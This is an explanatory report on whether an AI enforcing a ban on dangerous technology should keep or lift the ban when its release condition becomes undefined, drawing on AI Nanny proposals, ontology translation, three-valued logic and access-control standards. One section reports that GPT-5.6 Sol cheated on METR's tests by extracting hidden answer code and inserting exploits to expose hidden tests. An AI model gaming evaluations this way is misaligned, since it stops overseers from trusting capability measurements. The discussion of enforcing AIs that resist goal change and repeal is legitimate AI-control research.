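# Fail-closed and fail-open defaults when the conditions for lifting an AI-enforced ban become undefined

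## Bans enforced by an AI and the conditions for lifting them

An AI-enforced ban is a prohibition on a dangerous technology that an AI system enforces in place of police, inspectors and courts. This system, called an enforcing AI, has the power to stop anyone from doing what the ban forbids. Most such proposals treat the ban as temporary, and one way to make it temporary is to include a release condition (also called an unlock criterion), a test that must be passed before the ban ends. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, attaches conditions to the prohibition it calls for, though it names no AI as the enforcer.

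The terms that define when a ban can be lifted may lose their original meaning while the ban is still in force. Knowledge, technology or institutions can change until a term like "AI system" or "qualified auditor" no longer refers to what it did when somebody wrote the rule. The enforcing AI must then either keep the ban or drop it, and nobody seems to have studied which it should do. The most relevant material is in old proposals for enforcing AIs, and in fields such as law, computer security and door hardware, where people have had to choose what a control does when it stops working. Those fields offer analogies, some of them loose.

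### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gave the idea its best-known form. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who was then running two software companies, and his worry was the Singularity, the point at which machines that improve themselves leave human understanding behind. He wanted to hold it off for a while. His instrument was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to think about any subject, with an intelligence perhaps as far above ours as ours is above an ape's. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would choose its actions by working out which ones best served an explicit set of goals, and the designers would build these in at the start:

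- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against raising its own intelligence quickly
- a mandate to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue the other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
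- a mandate to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals

Goertzel's argument for building an AI Nanny has five premises. Four are empirical: nobody can halt technological progress; it lets small groups do increasing damage with less skill and money; people will become less able to watch for this; and a Nanny is much easier to build than a technology with a high chance of bringing about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Without it, the other four would support a permanent Nanny. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. He admitted that he had no idea what people would want by then, which is why he wanted to give them time to find out.

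Goertzel returned to the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which allows for two versions, one that forestalls the Singularity eternally and one that delays it until humanity better understands how to bring it about well. *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a delay for a fixed time, a delay until certain conditions hold, and a permanent delay. A permanent ban has no release condition that could become undefined, and a calendar date is fairly robust, so the problem arises with the conditional version. The 2011 Nanny mostly relies on a time limit, but Goertzel suggested that if the time ran out with the hard problems unsolved, people might launch the Nanny again with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

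An AI does not need to be as intelligent as Goertzel's to enforce a ban. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* keeps the global policing but relies on narrow AI, software that excels at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. Turchin argues that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to postpone. He calls his version, a surveillance state run on narrow AI, "dangerous but realistic".

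### What a ban covers and what ends it

Suppose people give an AI this rule to enforce: nobody may train any "AI system" above a set capability until "every qualified human auditor certifies that its goals can be verified". The rule is invented, but like a typical real rule, it includes a technical term, a quantifier, a profession and a procedure.

The scope of a ban is what it forbids, which in this rule is training AI systems above the threshold. The release condition, the part about auditors, determines when the ban ends. Arguments about the two can sound alike, since a developer who wants to go ahead may say either "my project was never covered" or "the ban is over". But a mistake about scope lets one project through or blocks a harmless one, while wrongly deciding that the release condition has been met lets everyone go ahead at once, including whoever the ban was mainly meant to stop.

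In this rule, the word "its" ties the release condition to the scope, because the goals that the auditors have to certify are those of an AI system. If the term "AI system" becomes undefined, both the scope and the release condition become undefined too.

### Three ways for the condition to fail

Suppose that over a century or two people fit themselves with so much machinery, and move so much of their thinking onto computers, that nobody can identify an AI system separate from somebody's mind. The condition for lifting the ban, that auditors have certified the AI system's goals, would no longer apply because there would be no such system to audit. The ban would forbid nothing if its enforcement depended on the term "AI system". In practice, though, the enforcing AI would have to recognise training runs by something it could measure, such as the amount of computing they use. It would therefore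 still detect the merged people's large training runs, which they would be doing on parts of themselves.

Now leave the technology alone and let the profession die out. No qualified human auditors remain, perhaps because machines took over the work and nobody trained for it any more. Written in logical notation, the release condition is

∀x (A(x) → C(x)),

which reads: for every x, if x is a qualified human auditor, then x certifies. Standard logic counts a statement of this form as true when nothing is an A, because the only thing that could make it false is an auditor who withholds a certificate, and there are no auditors. The condition is trivially satisfied. A machine that evaluates it literally would lift the ban at the moment when nobody was left who could say whether lifting it was safe.

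In the last failure, a certificate counts only if a particular institute issues it, and a government dissolves that institute in budget cuts. AI systems and competent auditors still exist. But even if the auditors agree unanimously that they can verify the systems' goals, nothing they do counts as certification, so the condition for lifting the ban is impossible to meet.

These outcomes depend heavily on drafting. If the institute had been responsible for qualifying auditors instead of issuing certificates, its closure would eventually have left no qualified auditors, and the condition would have become true. The same budget cut therefore either makes the ban permanent or lifts it, depending on which term in the condition depended on the institute, and surely no drafter would intend that.

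All three cases count as an undefined condition, meaning a release condition that no longer gives a usable answer. The term is slightly loose for two of them. A machine that applies conditions literally gets no answer from an inapplicable condition, but it gets a definite yes from a trivially satisfied one and a definite no from an impossible one. In the last two cases, the machine would never use a default, because nothing would indicate that it needed one.

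An undefined condition is different from a clear one that has not been met. If the institute is open, forty auditors hold the qualification and thirty-seven of them certify, the condition is unmet and the ban stays. A developer may think thirty-seven is plenty, but the rule is working as written, and some designers might want it to be that strict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that would enforce rules on AI development, in an arrangement where any one approver could in effect veto the whole industry. The paper suggests this might be a merit, since development would then need the consent of every major stakeholder, but it also expects that major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. Even an unpopular veto would be a decision by an approver, so the condition for lifting the ban would still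 be defined.

A reasonable test is whether the lack of a certificate still provides information about the danger. An auditor's refusal to certify a system after examining it is evidence that the system's goals are hard to verify, which was the reason for the ban. If the certificate is missing because the auditor's office has closed, its absence is evidence about budgets and not about the system.

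The test also helps with a borderline case. Suppose somebody proves mathematically that nobody can ever verify the goals of a system above the threshold. The condition is then impossible to meet, but the reason is the same danger that the ban addresses, so it seems more natural to say that the rule is working and has turned out to be permanent. The distinction needs guarding against misuse, because people who dislike a ban will have every reason to describe an unmet condition as meaningless.

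### Doors that fail closed and doors that fail open

When a release condition is undefined, an enforcing AI can keep the ban in force (fail closed) or lift it (fail open). The terms come from engineering. Greene's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* describes two kinds of electric door lock. One needs power to stay locked, so it opens in a power cut. The other needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. The trade calls the first "fail-safe" and the second "fail-secure". Computer security uses "fail-safe defaults" to mean nearly the opposite, a system that refuses access unless it finds a permission. The terms "fail closed" and "fail open" avoid this confusion.

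Either default can hurt people. The Prince George Citizen, a newspaper in British Columbia, reported on a hospital where the psychiatric ward's seclusion rooms unlocked during a planned power outage. A patient at high risk of violence walked out to the nurses' station and threatened staff and other patients. Staff usually held the doors shut by hand during outages. Associated Press (2021) described the opposite arrangement at a jail in Marion County, Indiana, where the power and the backup generator both failed. The inmates stayed locked in their dorm, fights broke out, and 28 of them needed treatment. The locks were only part of the trouble, since the jail had also lost its lights and cameras, and there was no security breach, which jail locks are meant to prevent.

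A manual override is of little use if the people who need it cannot find it or do not know it exists. *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 15 people who died in crashes in which Tesla doors could not open, though some might have died even if the doors had worked. These cars have a mechanical release for when the electronics fail. One owner, whose car caught fire after a head-on collision, said they could not find the release and had to climb out through a rear window. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator turned down that owner's request for a defect investigation, but agreed to start considering a rule that would require an obvious way out.

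Security engineers have tended to prefer the closed default. Massacci, a researcher at the University of Trento, points out that this preference assumes "denied access" is a safe state. That was a fair assumption when secure systems were meant to prevent unauthorised use of stored information, but it is plainly false for a burning car. Under the ban on training AI systems, denied access means that the world goes on without the stronger AI, and whether that is safe depends on what else threatens the world. Turchin, who wants the ban, concedes that postponing AGI could leave humanity to succumb to another catastrophe, such as a biological one.

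Lock designers can avoid this dilemma in a way that drafters of bans mostly cannot. Greene points out that the choice between the two products affects only the outside of the door, and that most locks let people leave from the inside whether or not the power is on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a somewhat similar safeguard, a "baseline ruleset" under which the chips would permit any computation at a small enough scale, whatever the approvers did. However, the paper calls this technically very challenging for early versions. The rule about auditors has no similar exception.

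### Why the choice is harder for an enforcing AI

When the condition for lifting a statutory ban becomes undefined, the problem is usually minor. Prosecutors can decline to enforce it, a judge can give the obsolete term a sensible modern reading, and the legislature can repeal the ban. If none of them acts, people can still break the law and see whether it is enforced. Because the statute's effect depends on so many people's decisions, a legislature can often leave the default unspecified without serious consequences.

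An enforcing AI built to Goertzel's list would remove most of those people from the process. Worldwide surveillance backed by robots would prevent anyone from quietly ignoring the rule. The AI's inhibition against changing its goals would rule out ordinary repeal, and its mandate to prevent threatening technologies would cover any tool that people might build to switch it off. This rigidity is deliberate, because if people could easily persuade the AI to lift a ban, the first to try would be those the ban was meant to stop.

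Two items on the list might allow the ban to be lifted. The inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose might help if nearly everyone wanted the ban gone, but it does little when opinion is split, and a machine could decide that continuing the ban is not a new act. The mandate to listen to people who think the machine is misreading its goals is more promising, though Goertzel granted that the Nanny might misread this mandate too and become closed-minded about everything else. He thought the problem had no perfect solution, and advised getting a feel for such a machine before giving it much power. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

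Waiting for the enforcing AI to wear out may not end the ban either, because the ban could be passed on to its successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help it trample on other states, given that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. One possible answer is for each system to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could make this work reliably over many generations. It also warns that the method could lock in a badly chosen principle, and would probably mean suppressing people's ability to modify an AI's goals, an ability that researchers often regard as a prerequisite for preventing accidents. A release condition passed down in this way would still apply to systems built long after people had forgotten what "auditor" was meant to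 refer to.

Much then depends on how well the AI can interpret its own rule, and the proposals differ on this. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose objection TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg summarise, held that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Turchin's narrow system is an attempt to avoid having to solve them. But a narrow system seems less likely to detect that "AI system" no longer means anything, or that the auditors have all died, and more likely to keep applying the test as written. A system capable of detecting such changes could also wrongly conclude that a valid condition had lapsed.

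## How a machine detects and evaluates a condition that no longer applies

Before an AI enforcing a ban can fall back on a default, it must detect that a term in the release condition no longer fits the world. It must then evaluate a condition that may be only partly broken, and recognise when there is no answer. AI researchers and philosophers have studied detection, mostly through toy examples. Database designers and security engineers have more experience with evaluation, because their software handles missing information every day.

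### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a method for translating a machine's goal when the machine changes its ontology, the set of things and states it uses to model its surroundings. A programmer who specifies a goal by hand must define it in terms of one ontology. If the machine later adopts a better one, the goal may refer to things that the new ontology does not contain, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, a machine has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its model, which uses only classical physics, defines temperature as the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so a machine that switches to a quantum ontology cannot determine which states count as success until it has translated the goal.

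A designer can avoid this problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the machine's inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same however the machine's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world outside the machine, and inputs are only a proxy for that world that the machine may try to manipulate. A ban's release condition could also be defined by an input, such as "lift the ban on receipt of this coded message". That condition would never become undefined, but meeting it would not show that the danger had passed, and anybody who stole the code could end the ban.

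De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. He assumes that each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step the machine acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the machine receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. A model therefore consists of a transition probability matrix Tˣ for each action x and a matrix A of sensor probabilities. The old model's matrices are T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ˣ and A₁.

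The translation is a map φ from the new model to the old. It takes each new state j to a probability distribution over old states, where φᵢⱼ is the weight on old state i. If the original goal gives old state i a score of U(i), the machine can then score new state j:

U′(j) = Σᵢ U(i) φᵢⱼ

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, from old states to new ones, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another,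 and chooses φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible:

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(His printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms. It looks like a slip, since his text describes the version above.)

This method uses only the behaviour of the states, not their names. That is attractive for a ban, because a developer could not escape it by calling an AI system something else. But somebody is a "qualified human auditor" largely because an institution has designated them as one, so a method that ignores labels may have trouble identifying the auditors again after the institution has changed.

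### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that the machine initially models as having four cells. The machine can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program searched for φ and ψ by hill-climbing, making small improvements until no small change helped. It settled on different answers from different random starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs. The goal "stand at the right end" carries over exactly, with the new right-hand cell scoring 1 and the others 0. He did not try a goal about an interior cell, but his map contains the weights for one. Suppose a ban ends when the machine stands in the third of the four cells from the left.

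| Cell in the new corridor | Score for "right end" | Score for "third of the four cells" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

In the old four-cell corridor, the cell was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new five-cell corridor, the third cell from the left is the middle one, and the second from the right is the fourth. The translation gives the fourth cell full weight and the middle cell a weight of about a half.

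The 0.496 reflects an open question about whether the machine's location counts as "the third cell", so the machine can get this number even when it knows exactly where it is. Better sensors would not help, and neither would a cut-off. If the rule lifted the ban at a weight of 0.5 or more, the ban would stay in place by a margin of 0.004. But the corridor looks the same from either end, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map fits the two models equally well but gives a weight of 0.503. Whether the ban ended would depend on which of the two maps the search happened to find.

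De Blanc points out that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. A machine could use this round trip to detect broken terms, though he does not suggest it. It would need to start from its new terms, because starting only from the old ones would reveal little wrong. The old third cell, sent into the new model and back, returns to itself with a weight of 0.856. The new middle cell, sent into the old model and back, returns with only 0.276, and its two neighbours with 0.360 and 0.355. These low weights show where the old vocabulary no longer fits.

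De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, defined only for certain ontologies and computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when somebody replaces the machine's sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, and when the states are continuous. These would all matter for a ban that lasted a century. He wanted other people to work on the problem. Eight years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, still listed ontological crises among the open problems.

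The method also starts from a machine that has already adopted a new model, which a narrow enforcing AI like Turchin's might never do.

### Words that refer partly to two things

The half-weight in the corridor has a counterpart in the philosophy of science. Before Einstein, physicists used the word "mass" for what they took to be a single quantity. Relativity has two candidates for it. Rest mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, which is proportional to an object's total energy, grows as the object speeds up. Newtonian physicists believed that mass does not depend on motion and that momentum is mass times velocity. In relativity, the first belief is true only of rest mass and the second only of relativistic mass, so neither quantity fits both beliefs.

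In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field discussed cases where it is unclear which of two things people meant by a word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that sometimes no fact settles the matter, and that we should think of the word as "partially referring" to both.

This kind of ambiguity can stay harmless for a long time. For an airliner at cruising speed, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion. For a particle at 90% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is about 2.3 times the rest mass. Suppose a rule written in 1850 allows people to open a sealed chamber once everything inside has a mass below two units, and the chamber now holds a particle with a rest mass of one unit moving at that speed. The rule allows people to open the chamber if "mass" means rest mass, but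 not if it means relativistic mass. Whoever wrote the rule could not have specified which one they meant, because nobody had yet distinguished the two.

Philosophers disagree about how often this happens. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, but argues that what they refer to is normally settled anyway. If he is right, most changes in knowledge would leave a release condition usable. Paul Feyerabend took a more radical view, holding that the Newtonian concept of mass cannot be defined in relativistic terms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*).

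### Requiring every translation, or accepting any

Field was not writing about bans, but his account suggests two rules for an enforcing AI. The machine would collect all the acceptable translations of the release condition into its current concepts and evaluate the condition under each.

- The every-translation rule lifts the ban only if the condition holds under every acceptable translation. This is a fail-closed rule.
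- The some-translation rule lifts the ban if the condition holds under at least one acceptable translation. This is a fail-open rule.

When the translations agree, the rules give the same result, and the machine can ignore the ambiguity. In the corridor, the ban would end under both translations if the machine stood in the new fourth cell, and remain under both if it stood at either end. The translations differ only for the middle cell. This seems a better use of de Blanc's weights than a cut-off, because a weight near a half then indicates that the translations disagree, and the machine no longer has to use it to decide whether the ban ends.

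In Feyerabend's case, where the condition has no acceptable translation, both rules would do the opposite of what their designers wanted. The fail-closed rule lifts the ban if the condition holds under every acceptable translation. This is trivially true when there are no translations, just as "every auditor certifies" is true when there are no auditors, so the rule would lift the ban. The fail-open rule lifts the ban if the condition holds under at least one acceptable translation, and it would keep the ban because there is no such translation. The fail-closed rule therefore needs an extra clause requiring that at least one acceptable translation exists, and the fail-open rule needs one that lifts the ban when none does.

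The rules also have the opposite effect when a machine applies them to the scope of a ban. Suppose that the term "AI system" has come to have two translations, and that a training run counts as an AI system under only one. If the ban covers only what is an AI system under every translation, the run goes ahead. A designer who wants both parts of the ban to fail closed should therefore lift it only when the release condition is met under every translation, but apply it to anything that counts as an AI system under at least one. Using the every-translation rule for both would make the ban easy to avoid, even though it would also be hard to lift.

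The result under either rule depends on which translations count as acceptable. Under the every-translation rule, one far-fetched reading is enough to keep a ban in force, so the ban's supporters have a reason to keep inventing readings. Its opponents have the same incentive under the some-translation rule, where one reading is enough to lift the ban. De Blanc's measure of fit might exclude the worst translations, but it cannot choose between two that fit equally well, such as the mirror-image maps of the corridor.

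### One AI model with three time horizons

The same trouble can arise over months, without a scientific revolution. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not the time the model runs. The test uses more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

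In June, METR (2026) reported three different figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because its estimate depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

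Suppose a ban keeps a new model off the market until its measured time horizon is below 24 hours. The threshold is invented, and METR proposes no such rule.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Below 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
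| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | No |

The phrase "completes the task" has split into two meanings, roughly as "mass" did. It can mean solving the task or getting it marked as solved, a difference that hardly mattered while models rarely cheated. On the estimates, the every-translation rule would keep the ban because it requires the condition for lifting it to be met under both meanings, while the some-translation rule would lift the ban because one is enough.

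The confidence intervals add a different kind of uncertainty. Even under METR's standard method, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and includes the threshold, so a rule that required 95% confidence would keep the ban whatever the scoring. More testing could narrow that interval, but it could not show which scoring convention the drafters of the ban meant. An enforcing AI would do well to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately, since more testing is a reasonable response only to the wide interval.

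A drafter might try to prevent the dispute by writing METR's standard method, which scores cheating as failure, into the rule, but the definite answer this gives is possibly a bad one. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense when the aim is to avoid crediting a model with skills it has not shown. In this release condition it would favour lifting the ban, because a model that cheated more would get a lower time horizon and so look less dangerous.

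METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A machine instructed to check only the time horizon could not set aside the broken measurement and use other evidence in this way, unless its designers had allowed it to choose a new condition once the old one had failed.

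### Calculating with an unknown

A release condition usually has several parts, and a conceptual shift may make only one of them undefined. Ordinary logic cannot record this, because every statement in it is either true or false. The American logician Stephen Kleene devised a system with a third value, "unknown". Its tables for "and", "or" and "not" are as follows.

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q | not P |
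|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| unknown | true | unknown | true | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown | unknown |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

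The tables treat an unknown part of a condition as something that could be true or false. If the whole condition comes out the same either way, the machine can give that answer. Otherwise the whole condition is unknown too. Suppose a ban ends when auditors have certified the system and no state objects, but it is no longer clear what "auditor" means. If a state has objected, the ban stays, whatever "auditor" means. If no state has objected, the answer depends on the auditors, so it is unknown.

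Kleene's tables are sometimes more cautious than necessary because they evaluate each part of a condition separately, without accounting for the same unknown appearing twice. For example, a ban's release condition might be "either this is an AI system and auditors have certified it, or it is not an AI system". If auditors have certified it, but people have merged with their machines to the point where nobody can settle whether it is an AI system, the tables give unknown for each half and so for the whole. But the condition holds under both readings, because the thing is certified if it is an AI system and needs no certificate if it is not. The every-translation rule would therefore lift the ban, while a machine using Kleene's tables would fall back on its default. A designer might still prefer the tables because they are quick to compute and do not require anyone to list the translations.

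Three-valued logic only identifies an unknown, so a separate rule has to determine what happens next. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has two opposite rules for this. It marks a missing value as NULL, and comparing NULL with a number gives unknown. Suppose one project in a database of training projects has no risk score. If a user asks for the projects WHERE the score is below 10, the database leaves this project out, because WHERE keeps a row only if the test is true. But if the database has a CHECK constraint requiring every row to have a score below 10, it accepts the project, because CHECK rejects a row only if the test is false.

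The same test on the same missing score therefore fails closed in WHERE, which excludes the project, and fails open in CHECK, which admits it. A query for projects that do NOT have a score below 10 also misses the project, because the negation of unknown is still unknown, so the project appears on neither the safe list nor the unsafe list.

Drafters could choose between a fail-closed and a fail-open default by accident, through their wording. "Lift the ban if the auditors have certified" and "keep the ban if the auditors have not certified" are equivalent in ordinary logic. But if the certification is unknown, a machine that acts only on conditions it evaluates as true will keep the ban under the first wording and drop it under the second.

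### Four answers to a request for access

Access-control software makes the choice explicit. XACML 3.0, a language for writing rules about who may use which computer resources, comes from OASIS, a body that publishes technical standards. XACML divides the work between a decision point, which evaluates the rules, and an enforcement point, which grants or refuses access. The decision point returns one of four results:

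- Permit, if the rules allow the request.
- Deny, if they forbid it.
- Indeterminate, if it cannot evaluate the request, for example because a piece of information is missing, the network has failed or a calculation has divided by zero.
- NotApplicable, if no rule covers the request.

XACML's tables for combining the parts of a rule follow the same pattern as Kleene's. A later OASIS draft, for version 4.0, keeps the four results.

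The enforcement point's type determines how it handles Indeterminate or NotApplicable. A deny-biased enforcement point grants access only on Permit, while a permit-biased one grants it on any result except Deny. XACML also has a "base" type, whose behaviour OASIS leaves undefined when the result is neither Permit nor Deny. A ban with no stated default would leave the behaviour undefined too, but an engineer would eventually have to write code that either grants or refuses access.

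For a request to train an AI system, the deny-biased type fails closed and the permit-biased type fails open. Two details of the standard show that the permit-biased setting is fragile.

XACML treats an unmet condition the same way as a missing rule. Suppose the only rule is "permit training if every auditor has certified", and one auditor refuses. The rule then produces NotApplicable rather than Deny, because a rule whose condition is false has no effect. A permit-biased enforcement point would let the training go ahead, even though the condition was clear and had not been met. OASIS therefore strongly recommends adding a rule that turns NotApplicable into Deny. It notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission, and warns that this may be safe only in a closed environment where every request uses exactly the wording the rules expect. Elsewhere, a request can get past a prohibition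 because it gives a file's address in an unusual but valid form. Over a long ban, the vocabulary would change even if nobody tried to cheat, and requests could stop matching the rules for the same reason.

The other weakness concerns obligations, XACML's term for duties that accompany a decision. If an enforcement point cannot carry out an obligation, its bias determines whether it grants access. A permit-biased enforcement point that had to notify the auditing institute of every refusal would start granting access once the institute had closed, even though the decision point still returned Deny.

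Neither bias has to take effect immediately. OASIS allows an enforcement point of either type to consult another decision point first, or to revise its request and try again. When information is missing, the decision point can list what it needs. An enforcing AI could likewise report which term had failed and ask for help before it used its default. But retries need a limit. Massacci describes an attack that cut off the internet connection of a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. The heaters kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection, which eventually shut off the heat. Residents had a freezing week before people disconnected the system by hand.

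### Why security engineers deny by default

The classic case for the deny-biased setting comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, whose 1975 paper listed eight principles for designing secure computer systems. One, which they credited to E. Glaser, is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. They argued that the designer of a large system will fail to think some things through, and that refusal is safer in those cases. Richard Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to come in. Smith renamed the principle "Deny by default".

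Their other argument, which Massacci reprints, is that people are more likely to notice when a system wrongly refuses someone than when it wrongly admits someone. A mistake in a list of who may enter tends to leave out somebody who should be on it. That person complains, and an administrator corrects the error. If the system instead lists who may not enter, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should have stayed out. That person has little reason to report it, so the fault can go unnoticed as long as everything else works normally.

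Part of this carries over to an enforcing AI. A ban that continued by mistake would draw many complaints, but one that lapsed because a register of auditors came back empty might appear to have served its purpose. Complaints are less informative here than in an office, though, because every developer the ban stops has a reason to claim that the condition is broken, whether or not it is. Noticing a wrongful refusal also helps only if somebody can correct it. Saltzer and Schroeder could assume there was an administrator to do this, but some designs for an enforcing AI don't include one.

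Engineers who control physical machines have no settled rule for whether a system should fail open or closed. Massacci cites a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue of security measures that tells organisations to choose between the two but gives no guidance on how.

### Empty groups need a separate check

Everything described so far depends on the machine getting a result like "unknown" or "Indeterminate". But if no qualified auditors remain, a condition requiring certification from every qualified auditor evaluates to "true". Kleene's logic gives this vacuous result just as ordinary logic does, because there is no auditor whose certification could be unknown. Even the strictest fail-closed default is therefore never triggered.

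This can easily happen in real software that uses XACML. When a rule refers to a group of people, the decision point fetches a collection of values, called a bag. If it finds none, by default it gets an empty bag and no error. The function "all-of" tests whether something is true of every item in the bag by joining the individual results with "and", and it returns true if the bag is empty. A rule that permits training when all the auditors have certified would therefore return Permit if it found no auditors, and a deny-biased enforcement point would allow the training. The function "any-of", which tests whether something is true of at least one item, returns false for an empty bag.

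The obvious repair is to require that the group has members:

∃x A(x) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → C(x))

The repaired condition is that at least one qualified auditor exists and every qualified auditor certifies the system. An XACML rule can include the first check because XACML has a function that counts the items in a bag. If no auditors remain, the repair changes the result from true to false, and it stays false until somebody trains new ones. The ban therefore stays, which may be what the designers wanted, but the machine still cannot detect that the condition is broken, because it gets the same result when an auditor has examined the system and refused to certify it.

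An empty group should produce "unknown". XACML's MustBePresent setting does this by making the decision point return Indeterminate when a value is missing. The fail-closed or fail-open default then applies, and the machine can report what went wrong. The setting also covers the case where the auditors exist but the server holding their register is down. Without it, XACML's default is to give the decision point the same empty bag in both situations.

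If a ban lifts only when every auditor in a group certifies, a machine that checks only whether the group is empty may detect the problem too late. When one auditor is left, anyone who wants the ban lifted has only one person to persuade. A rule could instead treat the condition as unknown once the group falls below, say, ten members. Ten is arbitrary, but the threshold would alert people while there were still auditors to consult about a replacement.

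The machine should run the check on every group the condition depends on, including the bodies that issue certificates. If a government had closed the only institute whose certificates count, the machine would then return "unknown" instead of a definite "no".

A count cannot detect that a group's membership has changed. In an example from OASIS, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may edit the source code. The department merges with another, whose secretaries are called administrative assistants, and the rule now lets them edit the code. No group is empty and no value is missing. The decision point returns Permit, with no indication that "secretaries" no longer covers everyone it was meant to.

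## How staying closed can turn into permanent deadlock

Failing closed can lead to deadlock, in which a ban stays in force because its release condition can no longer be met or changed. This happened in 2017 to a group of wallets on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, after a user destroyed shared code that the owners needed to withdraw their money. Governments rarely get stuck this way, because a legislature or treaty body can usually vote to end the deadlock.

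Two government bans have come fairly close to permanent deadlock. California has barred new nuclear power plants since 1976, and the International Whaling Commission has set commercial catch limits of zero since the 1985/86 season. Both bans were supposed to be conditional or open to review. Neither is a clear case of an undefined condition, because their wording still means roughly what it did at the start. But they show how a closed default can last for decades even when people can still change the rule by ordinary means.

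### California's ban on new reactors

In June 1976, Californians voted on Proposition 15, an initiative that would have barred new nuclear plants until there was a permanent method of waste disposal that the state judged safe. The legislature passed its own laws as an alternative, and voters rejected the initiative.

The main provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *California § 25524.2*, bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear fission plant until it finds that there is a way to dispose of high-level waste, such as spent reactor fuel. The technology or means of disposal must have been developed, exist in demonstrated form, and have the approval of the United States "through its authorized agency". Disposal must be "permanent and terminal", though a method that allows later retrieval of the waste can qualify. The provision does not require a working disposal site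 at the time of the finding, so the condition is somewhat easier to meet than it first appears.

The Energy Commission must then report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days. In that time, either house can reject the finding by majority vote and send it back with reasons. If the commission repeats its finding, the legislature has another 100 days, but both houses must pass a statute to overturn it. If the legislature does nothing in either period, the commission may start certifying plants.

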